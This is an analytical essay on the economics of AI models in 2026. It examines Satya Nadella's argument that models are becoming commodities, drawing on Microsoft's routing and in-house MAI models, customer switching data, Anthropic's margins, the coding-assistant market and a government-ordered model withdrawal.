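| Step | Tasks | Price per task | Cost |
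|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 800 | 1 cent | $8 |
| Strong model, first attempt | 200 | 10 cents | $20 |
| Strong model, after a failure | 80 | 10 cents | $8 |
| Total | | | $36 |

Routing saves $64. The cheap model would have to fail on 90% of its tasks before routing cost as much as using the strong model for every task.

But the example leaves out undetected errors. If the company noticed only 40 of the 80 failures, it would redo fewer tasks and its bill would fall to $32, so routing would look like a better deal even though the results were worse. Fixing the 40 missed errors later would wipe out the apparent $68 saving if each cost an average of $1.70, which is less than the cost of a couple of minutes of someone's time. Routing therefore works best where software can check the answer, as with code that has to pass a test, and is riskier for work such as a market summary.

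Routing cuts the revenue of the strong model's maker by 72%, from $100 to $28. The maker still collects more than three quarters of what the customer spends on models, because its model handles the hard tasks and the tasks that other models fail. This is roughly the split between routine and difficult work that seemed likely from Nadella's argument.

Copilot's router for Office, which runs on a language model Microsoft built in-house, picks the model that costs Microsoft the least among those that can do the job without losing quality. Most users leave it on automatic. Microsoft's licence lets it run OpenAI's models for the cost of the machines alone, while it has to pay for Claude. When the router moves work from Anthropic to OpenAI, the reason is partly the terms of Microsoft's 2019 partnership with OpenAI and its later amendments, and a company without such a contract might make the opposite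 choice.

### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft can also avoid paying Anthropic by using its own models. Its first large text model, MAI-1-preview, came out in August 2025. Microsoft trained it on about 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a modest number given the company's data center capacity.

At its Build conference in June 2026, Microsoft announced seven models, including MAI-Thinking-1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft wanted models with a "clean lineage", built from the ground up without distilling other models, so that it could license them to companies for further training. He then added that some of Microsoft's performance gains came from a form of distillation at the very end, and in the same answer mentioned its rights to OpenAI's technology. It isn't clear which models he meant, so the claim that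 Microsoft builds its models from the ground up may need some qualification.

Accounts differ on how good MAI-Thinking-1 was. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*, Microsoft said the model matched Claude Opus 4.6 on a widely used coding benchmark at a lower price. The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* says the claimed match was based on human evaluations. It also reports that, on the benchmarks released at the time, the model trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by a wide margin and was about level with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V3.2. Opus 4.6 was also no longer Anthropic's latest Opus model, since Microsoft was running Opus 4.8 in Cowork that same month. MAI-Thinking-1 was probably useful for much ordinary work, but the evidence that it was a frontier model is weak.

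Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said in June that the goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" what Microsoft paid Anthropic. $2 billion a year is about $67 for each of the 30 million paid seats of Microsoft 365 Copilot.

In July, Microsoft began to move some work to its own models. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft was routing some features to MAI models. The affected products were Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, according to *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic models with its own AI in Excel, Outlook* (Sunil, 2026). Some headlines suggested a complete break, such as *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026), but Microsoft kept adding new models from OpenAI and Anthropic in the following months.

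Nadella gave results for several products on the earnings call at the end of July:

| Product | Microsoft's model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Excel | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Quality comparable to GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks, at significantly lower cost |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Developers accept more of its code; median token use 10% lower |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5 | Up to 84% lower GPU (AI chip) costs |
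| Dynamics 365 (business software) | MAI-Voice-2-Flash | 89% lower GPU costs |
| Security | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with Microsoft's harness | Better performance than Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost |

The Excel result is the most relevant to Nadella's argument because it is a comparison with a named model and the claim is limited to common tasks. If it is right, a small in-house model can do a large share of the work in one of the world's most widely used programs. The result shows nothing about uncommon tasks, where a frontier lab would expect to earn its money.

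The GitHub figures are harder to interpret. Developers might accept more code from the small model because it is better, or because the router gives it easier requests, and Nadella did not say which in his prepared remarks. For PowerPoint and Dynamics 365, he reported large savings but no measure of quality. Generating images and processing speech are also narrow tasks, and a specialized model has always had a good chance of costing less than a general one for such tasks.

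In security, Microsoft compared MAI-Cyber-1-Flash in a multi-agent harness with Mythos alone. The result doesn't show that MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is as good as Mythos, because the harness has several agents working on the problem. To show that, Microsoft would have to put Mythos in the same harness or test both models without one. The comparison does support Nadella's other claim, that much of the value is in the software around the model. A customer who needs to find security holes will care about the whole system's price and results, not how much each part contributed.

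Whether Microsoft or its customers benefit from cheaper models depends on how the customers pay. With a fixed subscription, Microsoft keeps what it saves by switching to a cheaper model, at least until competition makes it cut the price. The Decoder warned that Copilot customers could end up paying the same for weaker AI. GitHub Copilot and Cowork began charging by usage in mid-2026, which gives customers a better chance of sharing the savings.

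### Where substitution stops

As of June 2026, Claude was not available in all Copilot features and had not replaced OpenAI's models as the default, according to *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic’s Claude* (Berry, 2026). Microsoft widened access in September, when it brought Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Chat, Cowork and Copilot Studio, according to the technology blogger rquickenden (2026) in *New models and auto-routing come to M365 Copilot*.

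Legal constraints are harder to overcome. Anthropic is now a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf and under its safeguards. Berry noted that the data still left Azure. Microsoft has a separate administrator setting for using Claude in Word, Excel and PowerPoint for customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and European Free Trade Association countries. Since May 2026, organizations that have not approved Anthropic as a subprocessor cannot use its models in Copilot. A bank or hospital whose lawyers refuse approval therefore cannot replace GPT with Claude in Copilot, however good Claude is.

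Copilot Cowork was the Microsoft product most clearly tied to one supplier. Microsoft developed it with Anthropic from Claude Cowork, an agent that does long tasks on a user's computer. Copilot Cowork does them in the cloud instead. When Ben Thompson suggested in June 2026 that its model might not be easy to replace, Nadella answered that the version he was using already ran mostly on GPT. Thompson added a note to the published interview saying he could find no documentation for using Cowork with models other than Anthropic's.

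Both were probably right, since Nadella seems to have been describing a version that customers didn't have yet. When Cowork went on general sale that month, it ran on Claude models, with GPT-5.5 to follow, according to ITPro's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available*. Thompson's finding no longer holds, because Microsoft has since listed GPT-5.5 beside Claude in Cowork's documentation and later added the GPT-5.6 family. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced that OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, were also available for Cowork tasks from 20 November 2026.

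Microsoft took some months to make that change, although it controls the product and has a licence to use the supplier's technology. Its own models took longer to appear in Copilot's list of choices. In September, rquickenden still described them as coming soon, although Microsoft was already using MAI models behind the scenes in Excel.

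## Does the market behave as Nadella expects?

Microsoft needed months to add another supplier's models to Cowork, but one product is weak evidence about the whole market. If models are becoming commodities, customers should find it easy to switch, rival models should be about equally good, and their developers should earn thin margins. By late 2026 customers were using more suppliers and the best models were close in quality, but margins had widened, at least at Anthropic.

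### Do customers switch?

Microsoft reported in July 2026 that five times as many customers were building with several providers' models as at the start of the year. It did not give the number of customers, and Foundry had offered Claude only since November 2025, so the growth may have started from a low base.

Ramp, which sells company payment cards, has firmer evidence from the transactions of more than 70,000 businesses. In its *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), 52% of the businesses that used OpenAI or Anthropic used both. The share of American businesses using Anthropic rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July, overtaking OpenAI's. Ramp attributes such fast changes to the ease of switching suppliers, though many of these customers had evidently added a supplier without dropping the old one.

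Anthropic's contracts don't bind customers tightly either. In its S-1, the prospectus a US company files before going public, Anthropic warned that many customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. It has been offering discounts to customers who commit to minimum spending over several years. At the end of June, it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than its revenue for the previous three months. By comparison, Microsoft's contracted commercial revenue was more than seven times its quarterly revenue.

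But firms that pay two suppliers do not necessarily move work between them. The most detailed study of this, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), used company records from Azure and public data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection. Two of the four economists who wrote it work at Microsoft and one at Amazon. On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of those firms still gave more than 90% of their work to a single model, which the economists interpret as a sign that firms were experimenting with the others.

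That result may already be out of date. The Azure records end in June 2025, before Claude was available there, and OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models in them. A firm that used two models may therefore have had only one supplier. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps commonly used several models at once on OpenRouter, which offered a much wider choice. But developers who choose a marketplace for its variety are not typical buyers, and *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter has just under 1% of the market.

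In the OpenRouter data, even identical copies of a model do not seem to sell quite like a commodity. Anyone with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so several companies often sell the same one at different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimated that a host that cuts its price by 1% sells only about 1.1% more tokens, whereas a wheat farmer who undercut everyone else would expect to sell the whole crop at once. Hosts differ in speed and reliability, which may partly explain why customers do not switch more readily.

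### Similar scores, different prices

No model was ahead by the "massive distance" that Nadella said would prove him wrong. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each topped the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues used for roughly a year. From April 2024 the lead changed hands more often, usually by small steps. In November 2026 the top two models on Epoch AI's own index came from different companies, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress.)

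Customers don't necessarily treat models with similar scores as substitutes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its usage on OpenRouter grew almost exactly as fast as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost almost no usage. Buyers apparently wanted a better Claude more than the best model at the price. But this loyalty had limits. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and none of the ten most popular models in December had existed in February.

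Falling prices seem to strongly support Nadella's view. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 this year would cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after.

This measure follows a fixed level of ability, but the customers who pay most want the newest one. Suppose a lab releases the first model that can review a long contract reliably and charges $100 per review. A year later, three rivals can do it too, and the price is $8. By then the first lab has a model that can check all the documents in a company takeover, and it charges $100 for part of that work. The price of each ability collapses soon after it appears, but the lab can still charge $100 because it always has a newer ability that its rivals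 lack.

The price of a model can fall without reducing its maker's margin. If better chips and software cut the cost of running a model 13-fold and its maker cuts the price 13-fold, the maker keeps the same percentage of each sale. A price trend alone therefore can't show whether competition has reduced margins.

The newest models have not been getting cheaper to use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running frontier models was rising 3 to 18 times a year, even as older levels of capability became cheaper. According to Demirer and colleagues, makers of closed models usually keep the launch price for a model's whole life and often charge about the same for its successor. Both findings can be true if newer models use many more tokens for each task.

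Nadella relies on open-weight models to keep prices down, so it matters how far they are behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* put the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card a year or less behind. Larger open-weight models, which need data-center hardware, should be closer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) gave benchmark leads a half-life of six to twelve months, a rougher estimate that suggests a similar gap.

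Customers have been slow to switch to cheaper open-weight models. On OpenRouter, these models cost almost 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark scores. Their share of tokens rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December after xAI released a popular closed model for coding. Because open-weight models cost about a tenth as much, 25% of tokens amounts to only about 3% of spending.

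Either the benchmarks miss something customers care about, or customers distrust open-weight models for reasons such as privacy and weak support. The second explanation would be better for Nadella, because a cloud company can sell the missing support. The two kinds of model may also coexist simply because customers' tasks differ in value. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, predicts that customers with low-value tasks will choose cheap open models, while those with high-value tasks will stay with premium ones. It predicts that premium makers will then cut prices mainly for the customers in between.

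### Margins at Anthropic

Dylan Patel told Nadella in November 2025 that Anthropic's gross margin on inference (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers) had risen from well below 40% to above 60% that year. It had risen despite more Chinese open-weight models than ever and stronger competition from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Nadella was counting on buyers like Microsoft to replace overpriced models.

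The margin has since risen further. Anthropic had revenue of $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers, according to Kahn. That is a margin of 85%, which matches Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Revenue grew 1,300% in a year and serving costs only 135%, which implies a margin of about 12% in the first half of 2025. Epoch AI, working from press reports, put the margin for all of 2025 at 40%, so it must have been around 50% in the second half.

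| Period | Revenue | Cost of serving customers | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 (implied) | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | 12% |
| July to December 2025 (implied) | $3.3 billion | $1.7 billion | 50% |
| January to June 2026 | $16.3 billion | $2.4 billion | 85% |

The implied figures are approximate because they combine a prospectus with press reports, but they closely match what Patel said. Nadella expected competition to hold margins down, but it did not do so in the following months.

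Accounting may explain some of the 85%. You and Bye (2026) point out in *An update on AI's most important number* that when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of such sales. Anthropic must therefore count the cloud company's share as a cost. If the $2.4 billion doesn't include that cost, Anthropic keeps less of each sale than the margin suggests.

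Scarcity may be another part of the explanation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold. In a shortage, sellers can charge high prices even for interchangeable goods. But a shortage of computing power should mainly enrich the computers' owners, unless the labs had secured capacity earlier on cheaper terms. In that case, the labs' margins could fall as those contracts end.

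Gross margin also leaves out the cost of developing the models, which is what Nadella's "winner's curse" is about. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research in the first half of 2026, four times what it spent on serving customers. Its gross profit of $13.9 billion covered this, and was more than three times the $4.1 billion that Epoch AI reports for Anthropic's training in all of 2025. Some of the 2026 income came from newer models, and Anthropic also had to pay salaries. Even so, it looks as if its 2025 research paid for itself before anyone could copy the results.

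It is unclear whether this can continue. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026, then lost $567 million in the third, when it spent $5 billion on short-term computing. Nadella has a point here, because much of the money went to companies that rent out machines. In the second quarter, Anthropic's operating margin was about 8% and Microsoft's was 45%. This is not a fair comparison of AI businesses, because Microsoft's figure includes Windows and Office, which are decades old, but Anthropic's 85% is clearly not the profit its owners will receive.

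OpenAI's revenue was more than $40 billion a year in August 2026, according to You and Bye, three times what it had been a year before. Anthropic's had reportedly reached $65 billion, though differences in accounting exaggerate its lead. Every other company that specializes in building models, including Mistral and the Chinese labs, was below $1 billion at last count. Nadella was right that there would be more than one winner, but if models were interchangeable, it would be odd for two companies to earn so much more than all their specialized rivals.

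### Coding assistants

Coding is a good test because Microsoft started in the lead. Dylan Patel estimated that coding assistants brought in about $500 million a year at the end of 2024, and that GitHub Copilot had well over half of the market, perhaps nearly all of it. A year later the market was worth $5 billion to $6 billion and Microsoft had less than a quarter of it. GitHub Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code and the startup Cursor each had sales of around $1 billion, and OpenAI's Codex had $700 million to $800 million.

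Nadella told interviewers that Microsoft had "no birthright" to the market. He also argued that a smaller share of a larger market can be the better business. Microsoft has a much lower share of cloud computing than it had of the older server market, yet the cloud business is larger by orders of magnitude. The argument also holds for revenue in coding, where Copilot's sales roughly doubled while its share fell sharply. It is less certain for profit, because Microsoft has to pay a company that sells a competing assistant when Copilot uses Claude.

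Copilot continued to grow in 2026. It had 50 million users by July, compared with the 26 million subscribers Nadella had mentioned the previous November. Its revenue rose more than 60% in one quarter, though some of that rise may come from the usage-based charges Microsoft introduced that quarter.

PitchBook put Claude Code's revenue at $2.5 billion a year and its share of enterprise coding at 54%. The revenue figure was probably soon out of date, because Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters. Microsoft reports different measures, so the two companies can't be ranked exactly, but a model maker appears to have taken the lead in selling coding tools to large companies.

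This counts against Nadella's view that the owner of the scaffolding has the advantage. Microsoft owned GitHub, where developers store their code, and VS Code, the editor in which many of them write it, but it still lost share. Dylan Patel observed that OpenAI's revenue grew rapidly once it had a coding model about as capable as Anthropic's, which suggests that customers were paying for the model. It also shows that a rival could catch up with Anthropic.

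PitchBook explains this differently, arguing that Claude Code is now so embedded in customers' compliance rules and their systems for testing and releasing software that a better rival model would not displace it. This is hard to reconcile with Ramp's finding of low lock-in, though a large bank's software department may well find it harder to switch than the average Ramp customer. If PitchBook is right, Nadella correctly saw that the scaffolding around models would be valuable but was too optimistic about who would own it, because AI labs can build it too.

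Microsoft earns something from its rivals' success, because their agents put much of the code they write on GitHub. By July 2026, one in three GitHub pull requests (proposals to change a program's code) involved an agent. Microsoft has also been building Agent HQ, which puts competing agents into one subscription. Nadella has compared it to cable television. Dylan Patel expected GitHub to grow whichever agent won, but only by perhaps 10% to 20% a year, whereas sales of the agents themselves had grown tenfold.

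### When a supplier fails

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers got them back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anyone who had built on those models needed an alternative for those 19 days.

Suppose a company has an agent that does $10,000 worth of work a day. Without a replacement, the company loses $190,000 over the 19 days. If it has already tested a second model that does the work 80% as well, it loses only $38,000, a saving of $152,000. A company therefore has good reason to keep its models replaceable even if they are far from interchangeable, and the withdrawal supports Nadella's advice to customers more than his prediction about commodities.

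The saving depends on testing alternatives and getting lawyers to approve a new supplier before the day of the withdrawal. A company that only starts this work that day could easily use up the 19 days.

The episode barely shows in Anthropic's sales. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, according to Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, although the withdrawal took up a fifth of the second quarter. The quarterly total might look much the same whether customers fell back on Anthropic's older models, sent their work to a rival for three weeks or waited. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.95 billion, which means quarterly growth slowed from 147% to 46%. Some customers may have spread their work more widely after the withdrawal. But Williams also suggests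 that demand for Claude Code might be nearing saturation, and no company could keep more than doubling its sales every quarter for long.

A second American lab would not have been a perfectly safe alternative, because one government can restrict several suppliers at once. Lawfare notes that OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Nobody else can switch off an open-weight model that a company has downloaded and runs on its own machines, so such a model may be worth keeping as a backup even if it is too weak for everyday use.

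### Why cheap models suit Microsoft

Economists call two goods complements when people use them together, like cars and petrol. If one becomes cheaper, people buy more of the other. AI models and cloud services are complements, so Microsoft gains when competition drives down the price of models.

Suppose each job an agent does requires $6 of model use and $3 of cloud services, and the cloud services cost Microsoft $2 to provide. At $9 a job, customers order 1,000 jobs and Microsoft makes a profit of $1,000. If competition then cuts the price of the model use to $1, a job costs $4. Customers order 3,000 jobs, and Microsoft makes a profit of $3,000 without changing its own price. Sales at the lab that sells the model fall from $6,000 to $3,000, even though it does three times as much work.

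Microsoft's gain depends on how many more jobs customers order at the lower price. If they order only 1,100, Microsoft gains $100. Demirer and colleagues think that total demand for tokens responds fairly weakly to price in the short run, though firms may find many more uses over several years. The gain also depends on why the model is cheaper. Microsoft benefits if the lab accepts a lower margin, but if the model needs less computing, Azure may rent out fewer chips for each job.

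Microsoft probably prefers cheap models on balance, but it would not want the labs to become too poor, because OpenAI could hardly pay for its computing if the prices it charges collapsed.

Nadella therefore has a commercial reason to predict that models will become commodities, and to encourage customers to make them replaceable. This is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but it doesn't make him wrong. He may also have chosen Microsoft's strategy because he already believed the prediction. Anthropic has the opposite interest, yet it told investors in its S-1 that it might have to cut its token prices. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, but this one would hurt Anthropic more than most because it has at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases to pay for.
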